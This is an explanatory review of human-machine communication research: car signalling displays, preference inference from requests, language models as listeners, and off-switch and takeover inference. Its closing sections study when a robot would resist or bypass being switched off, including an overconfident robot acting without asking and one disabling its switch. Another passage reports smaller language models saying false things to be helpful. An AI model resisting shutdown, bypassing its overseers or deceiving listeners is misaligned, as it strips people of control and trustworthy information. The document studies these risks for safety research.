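An automated car has nobody at the wheel to wave a pedestrian across, and any passenger may be asleep or reading. Designers have therefore proposed external displays, such as light strips, screens, sounds and projections onto the road, to replace the driver's gestures. Critics answer that few human drivers gesture and that pedestrians decide by speed and distance, so engineers would do better to make the car brake early and smoothly. Lee and colleagues suggest, for example, that an automated car could often give way by just slowing down, which human drivers did more often than stopping.

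Experiments on whether displays help pedestrians have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite some in which displays helped pedestrians to cross safely or feel safer, and others in which pedestrians understood the car no better with a display and went by its movement. They also describe an earlier test in which people rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". A pedestrian who mistook the second message for the first could step out in front of a car that was pulling away.

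*Investigating HMIs to Foster Communications between Conventional Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (Avetisyan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more favourable results for drivers. Forty-four students drove in virtual reality through intersections where the traffic lights had failed and an automated car was approaching. The automated car either gave way or took priority. Participants saw no message, a message on the front of the automated car, or the same message on their own windscreen. With the windscreen message, they understood the situation best and trusted the automated car more, and their mental workload rose less than in the other two conditions.

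The measure of understanding favoured the displays, however. The researchers asked participants whether the lights were broken and who had right of way, and the displayed message contained both answers. The study does show that the same words worked better on the windscreen than on the other car. But a windscreen display requires equipment in the human driver's car, and it is no use to a pedestrian.

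Avetisyan and colleagues also cite studies that measured what drivers did. In one, displays on automated cars helped drivers decide sooner and shortened the time they took to cross. In another, where two cars met on a stretch of road wide enough for only one, a display with two arrows led to shorter passing times and fewer crashes than other designs. But they also cite a study where some displays confused pedestrians, who took longer to cross and made more mistakes.

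The rarity of gestures does not settle the dispute, because an average over hundreds of easy crossings reveals little about the few difficult ones. Schumann and colleagues' simulations suggest where a signal would matter. Their cars could send two signals, one asking what the other car intends and one announcing an intention to give way. Sending either takes a little effort, so a car asks only when it expects to learn enough from the answer. Asking is most useful when the car estimates that the other is equally likely to give way or not. Sadigh and colleagues' car edged forward by the same reasoning, but Schumann and colleagues' cars ask instead of intruding.

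In one run at the uncontrolled intersection, cars A and B started at equal distances. Both began braking and asked at 3.4 seconds, but neither fully detected the other's question. B soon asked again. A estimated that it was slightly behind, first signalled that it would give way at 5.2 seconds, and signalled continuously from 6 seconds. B then sped up and crossed. With signals available, every run at this intersection ended with one car going first, even when neither started with a lead. When the cars could communicate only through movement, nearly half of the runs with no lead ended in deadlock.

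### When a cue misleads

Traffic rules can also help settle who goes first. Schumann and colleagues also simulated the intersection with stop signs and a rule that whoever is closer to the crossing point goes first. Such a convention lets each car rule out much of what the other might otherwise do. In runs where the cars started at equal distances, deadlocks fell from nearly half to 20%, and to none when the cars could also signal.

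The rule created new problems for cars that had not needed it. A car with a lead of 5 metres or more had always gone first without the rule, but with it the trailing car sometimes braked so late and so hard for the stop sign that it ended up in front, and each car assigned itself priority. In other runs, each assigned priority to the other and both stood still. Collisions occurred in less than 1% of runs with the rule. Human drivers may make similar mistakes. Schumann and colleagues cite research showing that people can take another road user's cautious approach as an offer to give way, and then drive on aggressively.

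In these runs, the cars' signals matched what they did. *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling) notes that most models of traffic communication assume that road users cooperate towards shared goals. It instead treats the encounter as a non-cooperative game, where each side pursues its own interest, and includes "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that involve no sacrifice and do not bind the sender. A light that signals "I am giving way" is close to cheap talk. Braking is more credible, because a car that has slowed down has already lost some time and is easier to pass in front of.

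To test the effect of a false message, Schumann and colleagues programmed car B to signal that it was giving way while driving on at a constant 10 metres a second. In the run they describe, car A had a lead of 4 metres. At 4.4 seconds, A accelerated slightly because of the signal. B was then about 25 metres from the crossing point and could still have stopped there by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. At 5.8 seconds, B was about 11 metres away and would have had to brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. By then A no longer believed the signal, since a car that meant to give way would have started to slow. A braked, but it was already only about 7 metres from the crossing point, and the cars collided.

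Most of the collisions happened when A's lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres. With a larger lead, A got across in time, and with a smaller one, it became suspicious sooner and stopped. So the false signal did the most harm in close cases where going first looked just about safe, and a cautious driver who ignored the signal would have had time to brake.

Schumann and colleagues did not compare their model with human data, so it is unknown how often such collisions would happen in real traffic. The simulated cars perceive signals equally well at any distance and never misunderstand one by accident. They may also be easier to deceive than people. In the model, only a signal, not the other's speed, can change a car's belief about whether the other means to give way. When the other fails to slow, the car's predictions can drift away from that belief, as they did in the collision.

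Letting speed and position count towards the belief would be more realistic, but Schumann and colleagues warn that it could create a feedback loop. A car that assigned a high probability to the other car giving way would predict that the other car will slow down. It might then treat that prediction as further evidence and raise the probability again before the other driver had braked.

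## Instructions that reveal more than they say

A light that signals "I am giving way" applies to a single encounter, but an observer can keep using what it learns from a person's words. When a traveller tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight", she wants one seat on one day, but the assistant also learns something about which flights she would like next month. Her request is an action she chose from alternatives, like a reach or a bid, so the assistant can consider both why she wanted that flight and why she described it in those words.

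### What a request for a flight reveals

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a program that infers a traveller's preferences from both the flight she asks for and the words she uses. Earlier programs worked out which flight she meant, then inferred the preferences that would make it the best choice without considering her wording. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, such a program cannot determine whether she likes JetBlue or high prices. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have asked for "the expensive flight" suggests that she likes JetBlue.

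The program assumes that a speaker has two reasons for choosing her words. She wants the listener to pick the right flight now, and she wants to describe her preferences so that the listener will choose well later:

P(u | r, M) = α × P_action(u | r, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | r)

Here u is the utterance, r is the speaker's set of preferences and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability that she would say u to get the flight she likes best. P_reward is the probability that she would say u to describe her preferences, whatever flights are available. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness", because a high α means she cares mostly about the present booking. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her words, and updates this inference after each new request.

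An example with invented numbers shows what each part contributes. Two flights are available, an expensive one with JetBlue and a cheap one with Delta. The traveller has only one preference, and the program assigns equal probability to it being for JetBlue, for expensive flights (perhaps because the tickets are flexible) or for cheap flights. She can say "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight", "the Delta flight" or "the cheap flight".

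If she likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, she wants the first flight, and two of the phrases identify it equally well. P_action for "the JetBlue flight" is therefore 1/2 in both cases, and 0 if she likes cheap flights. For P_reward, suppose she picks the phrase that matches her preference with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. With α at 0.5, the probability that she says "the JetBlue flight" is 0.6 if she likes JetBlue, 0.3 if she likes expensive flights and 0.05 if she likes cheap ones. The program's beliefs after hearing it are:

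| What she likes | Action only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 50% | 78% | 63% |
| Expensive flights | 50% | 11% | 32% |
| Cheap flights | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Next month, JetBlue has the cheap flight and Delta the expensive one. A program that considered only the action would have to choose at random. One that considered both the action and the description would book JetBlue with 68% confidence, since she would want that flight if she likes either JetBlue or low prices. A program that considered only the description would be 89% confident, which is too high if she had both aims in mind.

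To collect real requests, Lin and colleagues paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received preferences over eight features such as airline, price and number of stops. In the first round, the user described the best of three flights to the other player, the assistant. In each later round, with three new flights, the assistant could guess which one the user wanted or ask for another description. A correct guess earned the pair 25 points, a wrong one lost them 100 and asking lost them 20, so users benefited from teaching their preferences early. The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some users described only the current flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others tried to list everything they cared about.

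Lin and colleagues tested the program on 91 of these games. After each request, the program used its estimate of the user's preferences to choose a flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three. The full program chose the right flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only the description and 52.8% using only the action. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a program that knew three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the others would be right 60.2% of the time.

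Most of the gain over the older approach thus came from the wording, but the balance shifted during a game. The description helped most after only one or two requests, because people tended to mention whatever they felt most strongly about. They kept mentioning the same things in later requests, whereas each new flight they wanted gave evidence about all eight features. The full program's advantage over the description-only one became statistically significant after five or more requests.

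Considering what else the user could have said also improved the program's accuracy. When Lin and colleagues had it infer preferences directly from the user's words, without calculating how likely the user was to choose those words over others, accuracy fell to about 53%. The program only approximated the set of alternatives, using short utterances from the training data.

The program also used the same α of 0.5 for everyone. It would have reached 62.9% if it had correctly chosen, for each request, whether to rely on the action or the description, but often there is no way to tell which is right. Someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be using the name to identify the flight. Real users may also be harder to understand than the players in the 91 test games, which were the highest-scoring games and so the ones with the best communication. On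 the other hand, the researchers assigned preferences at random, whereas a real assistant could use the fact that most people prefer cheaper flights.

### Whether the speaker wants to be believed or acted on

Lin's program assumes that people describe their preferences truthfully. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) consider speakers who may have other aims. Suppose a friend is about to step into a busy street. A speaker who only wanted to give her accurate beliefs could just as well mention a passing cloud. A speaker who wanted her to take a particular action would say "Cross after that car passes!", and one who wanted her to choose well for herself might say "Look both ways!", which will also help her at the next street.

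The paper compares these aims in a simulated game. Each object has a colour and a shape, and is worth the sum of their values. For example, green is worth 2, blue is worth −2 and a circle is worth 1. The listener must choose one of three objects without knowing these values. The speaker knows them all and can send one message giving a true or false value for one colour or shape.

A belief-oriented speaker makes the listener's beliefs about the objects' values as accurate as possible. An action-oriented speaker maximizes the probability that the listener takes the best object. A combined speaker maximizes the expected value of whatever the listener takes, so it also tries to steer her away from the worst object.

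The last two speakers have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the best object is the only circle among the three. With the paper's settings, a listener who hears the truth, that circles are worth 1, will take it 91% of the time. If she hears that they are worth 2, she will take it 99.5% of the time. The false message works better now, but it leaves her with a distorted belief for later choices. The simulations showed this effect over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

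| Speaker | Objects considered | True messages | Average value, this choice | Average value, any choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | none | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-oriented | the three on offer | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | the three on offer | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Action-oriented | all nine | 44% | – | 0.75 |
| Combined | all nine | 53% | – | 0.95 |

The action-oriented and combined speakers more than doubled what the listener earned from the choice in front of her, but mostly by sending false messages. When they had to consider all nine possible objects, they told the truth more often and their messages were more useful in general. A combined speaker that always picked its best message was then entirely truthful.

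The same sentence therefore supports different conclusions. If a belief-oriented speaker says that circles are worth 2, the listener can conclude that they are. If the speaker is action-oriented and thinking only of the present choice, the listener should conclude mainly that a circle is the best object available. The simulated listeners could not make this distinction because they believed every message. The usual experiments on pragmatic inference also cannot show which aim people have, because the speaker in them helps a listener pick out one correct object and all the others are worthless. When Sumers and colleagues simulated such a task, all three speakers behaved identically.

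In a later paper, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, ask when a speaker should give an instruction ("take the spotted red mushroom") and when a description ("blue mushrooms are bad"). The answer depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the message:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the value of the message for the choice at hand, and U_future is its average value over choices that may come later. If the horizon H is 1, an instruction is best, because the listener does as she is told. But an instruction is no help when the mushroom it names isn't there, so descriptions are better at longer horizons. At a long enough horizon, the simulated speaker described a colour that none of the mushrooms in front of the listener had, because that information would matter most in later choices.

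A listener who gets the horizon wrong will misread the speaker. If a guide describes only the mushrooms within reach because he expects to be there for the next choice, a listener who thinks he is teaching her to forage alone may conclude that nothing else matters. The paper proposes that the listener infer the horizon and the speaker's preferences together. It reports that in an online experiment the speaker model predicted what people said, and the listener recovered the preferences behind their words.

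In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had language models act as the speaker, a guide advising tourists on mushrooms. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo always told the truth when they could choose freely among 30 messages. Smaller models became more helpful when prompted to reason before answering, but often by saying false things that led the tourist to a better mushroom and would have misled anyone who took them as facts. The models are now old, but the experiment shows that an instruction to reason can change what a listener may conclude from a model's words.

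### Reading a request together with movements

People often give incomplete instructions because they expect their actions to supply the rest. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIPS, a program that uses both a person's instructions and her actions. It works in a grid where the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open only with a key of the same colour. If she asks for a red key and there are three, the program has to work out which one she means from where she is going.

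CLIPS assumes that the person has made a plan for both herself and the assistant, that she follows her part approximately, as a Boltzmann-rational person would, and that she mentions a few important steps of the whole plan in her request. For each gem, CLIPS calculates such a plan and how likely her movements would be if she were following it. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express that plan in the words she used. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities to get a belief about her goal.

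Two weak clues can be strong when combined. As a made-up example, suppose the request alone gives the four gems probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the movements alone give them 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Each clue leaves the first gem tied with one other. Together they give it a probability of 64%, and no other gem has more than 16%.

CLIPS must leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. An outsider watching two partners would rightly treat the movements of both as evidence of their plan. But if CLIPS did the same, it might infer from its own inactivity that the person's plan didn't require its help, when it was only waiting to find out what she wanted.

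CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost to the pair, given its remaining uncertainty. In one problem, a person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, so CLIPS fetches both. In another, she asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS cannot tell whether she wants the blue or the green gem, so it unlocks the door that leads to both.

On 30 such problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the movements. A hundred people who judged the same kind of problem averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's estimates correlated closely with their average judgments (0.93 for goals). Programs that took the request literally picked the right help much less often, and the pair needed about 1.5 times as many steps to finish. The advantage held on 25 problems in a simulated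 household. In one, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant should bring three of each.

The researchers wrote these problems themselves to cover various kinds of ambiguity, and a program played the person being helped. Ordinary requests may leave less to infer than these problems do. The method also has to consider every possible goal and plan in turn, which would be impractical in a real kitchen, and it cannot ask what the person meant. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, scored lowest, at 0.29, barely above chance. It saw only the last frame of each scene, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

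An assistant can also use what a person has done before. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) introduces a test in which a household agent sees a few demonstrations and then receives an instruction that leaves out the relevant preference. The agent must work out, for example, whether the person wants an apple washed, cut or microwaved before eating it. The paper's method states the inferred preference in words before planning, so researchers can tell whether a failure came from misunderstanding the person or from bad planning.

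### When people signal instead of acting

In the CLIPS model, people speak with a joint plan in mind. An experiment in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2025) supports this idea and exposes a weakness in a simpler rational speech acts model. The paper dates from a 2021 workshop but was posted in April 2025.

Twenty-eight students played a grid game, and the researchers kept the data from 21. Each student knew which of five coloured shapes was the target and could either walk to it or send a partner one signal naming a colour or a shape, such as "circle". Reaching the target earned 40 cents, each step by either player cost 5 cents, and the signal was free. The partner was a program, but the researchers told the students that it was intelligent and wanted to help.

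A barrier stood near either the partner or the student. In one example, the target was a circle near the partner, and there was also a purple circle. When the barrier stood near the partner, the partner would have had to walk a long way to the purple circle, so a student who wanted it would have fetched it themselves. "Circle" therefore had to mean the circle near the partner.

In these simpler problems, when the barrier was near their partner, students sent the signal it made unambiguous 91.4% of the time, compared with 77.1% when the barrier was near them. The simulated speaker showed the opposite pattern, sending that signal in 17.5% of trials with the barrier near the student and never with the barrier near the partner.

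For example, suppose the target is 2 steps from the partner and the purple circle is 3. The simulated speaker expects a partner who hears "circle" to pick either circle with equal probability. The pair would then earn 30 cents half the time and lose 15 cents the other half, so the signal is worth 7.5 cents on average. If the barrier moves so that the purple circle is 8 steps away, a mistake loses 40 cents and the signal is worth −5 cents on average. But a student who trusts the partner to realize that the purple circle is now the student's job expects to earn 30 cents.

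The model failed because its partner considered only what the word could refer to, and ignored that the student could have walked but chose not to. Bayes' rule can take this choice into account. If a student says "circle" nine times in ten when he wants the nearby target, and one time in ten when he wants the purple circle, a partner who at first thinks both equally likely can be 90% sure of the target after hearing the word. So the result counts against a model that considers effort only after interpreting the words, but not against the general idea that listeners reason about alternatives.

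The evidence for joint planning is also weaker than the contrast between 91% and zero suggests. Students preferred the same signal even when the barrier did not favour it, for reasons the study does not establish, so the barrier accounts for only about 14 percentage points of its use. In harder problems, where the signal still fitted two of the objects left to the partner, the barrier made no significant difference to how often students used it (65.4% versus 62.6%). The simulated speaker again used the signal less when the barrier was near the partner (2.5% versus 25.8%). But students decided faster in both kinds of problem when the barrier was near the partner, which suggests that it simplified their reasoning.

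A larger study shows that the recursive approach can predict people's choices better when it includes actions. In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018) had 168 pairs of online workers play 1,680 games. One player saw a letter on each object and the other saw a digit. The players had to find the object with a given letter and digit by exchanging messages of one or two words, and either could end the game by clicking on an object. In one game, the first player says "square" and the second replies "circle". The first player can infer that the square has the wrong digit, since otherwise her partner would have clicked on it. A model that included this kind of reasoning predicted the players' choices better than one without it, and removing planning for later turns from the model also made its predictions worse.

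Listeners also stop drawing these inferences when they doubt that the speaker chose the words for a reason, which a fixed model of the speaker would not allow. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) discusses experiments in which people heard requests such as "pick up the tall cup". They normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is a short one too, because the word "tall" would otherwise be unnecessary. This effect disappeared when the speaker mislabelled objects and kept adding redundant words, and the researchers had said the speaker had an impairment that affects language.

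The same problem arises when the machine is the one speaking. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a paper on alerts in a time-critical task, notes that programs that plan a series of messages around a listener's changing beliefs had been tested only on simulated listeners, which always fill in what the program leaves out. A person who gets a shortened alert may instead wonder whether the machine has missed something.

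### Language models as listeners

Recent tests suggest that language models do not automatically make such inferences well. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) adapted the flight task so that the assistant saw only which flight a simulated user chose, without any description. After each of five rounds, they tested its recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights.

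A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. The best of the eight models, Meta's Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. People who played the assistant for a subset of the users improved from 39% to 47%, also far below the program's accuracy. According to Google Research's summary of this work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

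Training helped a great deal, and it helped most when the examples included reasonable mistakes. Qiu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the recommendations of either the Bayesian program or an assistant that always knew the right answer. After five rounds, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 37% without this training, 76% when trained on the program's recommendations and 61% when trained on the assistant's. The program's early guesses were often wrong but reasonable given what it had seen, whereas nobody could have worked out the assistant's first answers from the evidence.

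Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the training had changed inside the models. In their test, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program agreed with it 84% of the time, and the one trained on right answers agreed 69% of the time. The researchers could read information about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models with a simple statistical method. But the model trained on right answers held more information than it used in its recommendations. Copying the other model's beliefs into it improved its agreement with the Bayesian program, but not to the other model's level, so it was worse at both forming beliefs and acting on them.

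These models are small or several generations old, and the tasks covered only half of what Lin's program does, because the users never spoke. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tests models on language. Most were more accurate at judging whether an answer was appropriate than at writing one. The gap was especially large for questions that rest on a false assumption, so a model may detect a mistake in somebody else's answer that it would make in its own.

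## A person who switches a machine off or takes the wheel

Someone who presses a robot's off button gives it much less information than a traveller gives a booking assistant when she describes the flight she wants. The traveller can phrase her request in many ways, so the words she chooses are informative. The person who presses the button usually doesn't explain why, and she may never have considered what the robot could learn from her.

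### What pressing the button rules out

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice against letting it finish the motion it had planned. If a person presses the button at time t, the robot stays where it was at time t for the rest of the task. For a person who always picks the better option, pressing the button means that

r(plan up to time t, then standing still) ≥ r(whole plan)

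A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes presses the button by mistake, so in her case a press only makes this ranking more probable.

The two courses of action being compared are identical before time t. If the reward adds up over time, pressing the off switch is therefore evidence only about what the robot was going to do, not about what it had already done. Suppose a robot is carrying a pan of hot soup to the table, and someone switches it off halfway across the kitchen. The robot can infer that she would rather have it stand there than finish the trip. It can't infer whether she was worried about its speed or about a child at the table, or what she would have liked best, which was probably something other than having it stop there.

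Jeon and colleagues write that when a person switches a robot off in a panic, the robot should infer that its next move would have had a "tragically low reward". The choice to stop the robot rather than let it continue doesn't support such a strong conclusion by itself, because people also stop machines for small reasons. The robot would need evidence that the person panicked or that stopping had a serious downside. A worker who halts a production line and loses an hour's output probably thought letting it run would be at least as bad.

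The inference also assumes that she knew the plan. If she thinks the robot's hand is about to knock over a glass, she will press the button even if the hand was going to turn aside in time. The robot would then wrongly conclude that she disliked its actual plan. Jeon and colleagues model punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. A robot that learns from its off button needs to account for people's expectations in a similar way. Legible motion would make such misunderstandings rarer.

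### What one takeover shows

The same reasoning applies to a driver deciding whether to take the wheel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated car's plan for the next few seconds is dangerous one time in a hundred. Letting the car continue is worth −10 to the driver if the plan is dangerous and 0 if it is not. Taking over is worth −1 in either case, because it takes effort.

With β at 1, a driver who faces a dangerous plan almost always takes over, but a driver who faces a safe one also takes over 27% of the time. After a takeover, the probability of danger is

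0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.27) = 3.6%

With β at 5, drivers take over from a safe plan only 0.7% of the time, and the probability of danger after a takeover is 60%. Drivers respond to real danger almost the same way in both cases, so the difference in that probability comes from how rarely they take over when nothing is wrong.

Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the plan's safety, such as wanting to stop for coffee. If they do this 1% of the time, the probability of danger after a takeover falls from 60% to 38%, because unrelated takeovers are then about as common as dangerous plans. At a rate of 5%, the probability would be 15%.

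A driver who leaves the wheel alone also gives the car evidence about danger. If she were always attentive and had no unrelated reasons to take over, her inaction would practically rule out danger. If she is attentive only 80% of the time, and never takes over when she isn't, her inaction lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.2%. The remaining 0.2% comes almost entirely from the times when she wasn't watching. She would also fail to react to a danger that she couldn't see from her seat.

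An engineer interpreting a takeover should find out how often drivers take over for reasons other than a dangerous plan. Inattention doesn't weaken the evidence from a takeover, because it makes takeovers rarer by the same proportion whether or not the plan is dangerous. To interpret miles without a takeover, she should find out how often drivers are watching. Unrelated takeovers don't weaken the evidence from inaction, because they make inaction rarer by the same proportion in both cases.

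Repeated inaction can be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the car follows the same plan round the same bend ten times and nobody takes over. If ten different drivers were each attentive 80% of the time, independently, the probability of danger would fall to about one in a billion. But if one driver made all ten trips, and there is a 20% chance that he never watches the road there, the probability would stay at about 0.2%.

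### Taking the wheel when she could have spoken

A driver may have other ways to intervene, such as a spoken command. Jeon and colleagues model this "meta-choice" in two steps, in which the person first chooses a kind of feedback and then a particular action within that kind. The first choice again follows the Boltzmann model. The value of each kind of feedback is the average reward of the outcomes she would produce by using it, and β₀ measures how carefully she chooses between kinds. A separate β accounts for mistakes within each kind, since someone may sensibly decide to push a heavy robot arm and then push it too far.

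Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the sensible choice. A robot that also considered the corrections she had rejected became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the fact that she had switched it off. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and because the person had not used the off switch, the robot could infer that reaching the goal mattered to her.

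In the takeover example, suppose the car accepts spoken requests, and drivers who want to stop for coffee ask nine times in ten instead of taking the wheel. Drivers who see danger have no time to speak, so they still grab the wheel. Unrelated takeovers fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the probability of danger after a takeover rises from 38% to 57%. But if drivers have stopped speaking to the car because it seldom understands them, the correct figure is still 38%.

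Jeon and colleagues found a similar risk in their simulations. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random but the robot assumed she had chosen it carefully, the robot formed beliefs far from the correct ones and later made worse choices. When she chose with even moderate care, a wrong value of β₀ distorted its beliefs very little. They suggest dropping the assumption if people prove bad at choosing between kinds of feedback. They also point out that people may avoid a kind of feedback because it takes a lot of effort, and a robot could mistake this for a preference about the task.

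The time available also affects the choice. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, ran two simulator studies of 54 people each, in which drivers responded to an automated car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. The studies compared the drivers' decisions with the best possible ones, based on the gains and losses that 315 survey respondents had assigned to each outcome. Drivers came close to the best decisions when they had more than about 3.5 seconds. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested.

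These hurried drivers made more similar choices, so a lower β, which describes someone who chooses more randomly, would represent them poorly. A better model would give them a strong preference for whatever looks safest at a glance. A hurried takeover would then be good evidence that the situation looked dangerous, but weaker evidence that it was dangerous.

### Why a machine would leave its off switch working

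A machine that can learn from being stopped may also be able to keep people from stopping it. AI safety researchers worry about this because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would do better by letting a person stop it.

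In their game, a robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action to her and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to get the best result for her. Switching off is worth 0, but only she knows what the action is worth.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and she always decides correctly, she lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by waiting because her decision depends on something it doesn't know. The general formula for this gain is

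gain from waiting = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to her, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person the gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is nearly certain that it is good.

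The result depends on the robot treating the press as a decision. If the switch were triggered at random, a 50% chance of interruption would make waiting worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that treated the person's presses as random would make the same calculation.

People also make mistakes. If the person errs with probability p, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth 6 − 10p, and the robot should wait as long as p is below 40%. The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should let whoever is less likely to be wrong decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not.

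A Boltzmann-rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. For such a person, and for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

P(override) is the probability that she decides against the robot's best guess. S is how quickly, on average, her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. The first term makes up for this loss if the robot is uncertain enough and she responds strongly enough to the action's value.

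Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. When it has several actions to choose from, a robot with too little information about the person's preferences will propose the wrong ones, and she can only stop them. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Further increases in uncertainty reduced its value, and the reduction was larger when the robot had more options.

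Too little uncertainty is more dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good when the evidence supports only 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it bypasses her. At 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The game therefore shows that an uncertain machine will accept being switched off if its uncertainty and its model of the person are realistic, though not that it always will.

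Other researchers have varied the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the Boltzmann model as unrealistic. It proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave later showed that the main results also require that there be no drawback to using the person's attention. In the example, if each question used up more than 4 units of her time, the robot would do better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another problem, that their robot has no other way to learn what she wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

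### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows and also what she wants. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has code that should delete some files on a person's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one, but she does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

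| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running it is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. Always waiting is worth 1 overall.

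The pair can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks her only when the code is new. She then knows from the question that the code is new, so she refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant and the person want the same thing and she never makes a mistake, but the best policy still requires the assistant to bypass her half the time because she can't see which code it has. If the assistant could tell her, she could make every decision and the average would be 2.

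The example also shows that a machine can combine a person's decision to stop it with its own information and conclude that the decision was wrong. Suppose the assistant always waits, has old code, and she refuses to let it run the code. It can infer that the computer runs version 1.0, because she would have agreed with version 2.0. But old code works on version 1.0, so running it would have been worth 3. She still made the best decision she could with what she knew. A driver who takes over because her car brakes for no visible reason may be in the same position if its radar has detected something ahead that she cannot see.

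Garber and colleagues prove two results for simpler cases. The machine can always wait for the person's decision without any loss if she already has all of its information, and it never needs to wait if it already has all of hers. Between these extremes, extra information never lowers the best average payoff, but in some games, giving the person more information makes the machine wait less often under the best policy. Letting the two exchange short messages can have the same effect, because a message may let them use a plan that was previously too risky, in which the machine acts alone more often. An engineer who gives drivers a better display therefore can't assume that the car should ask them more often.

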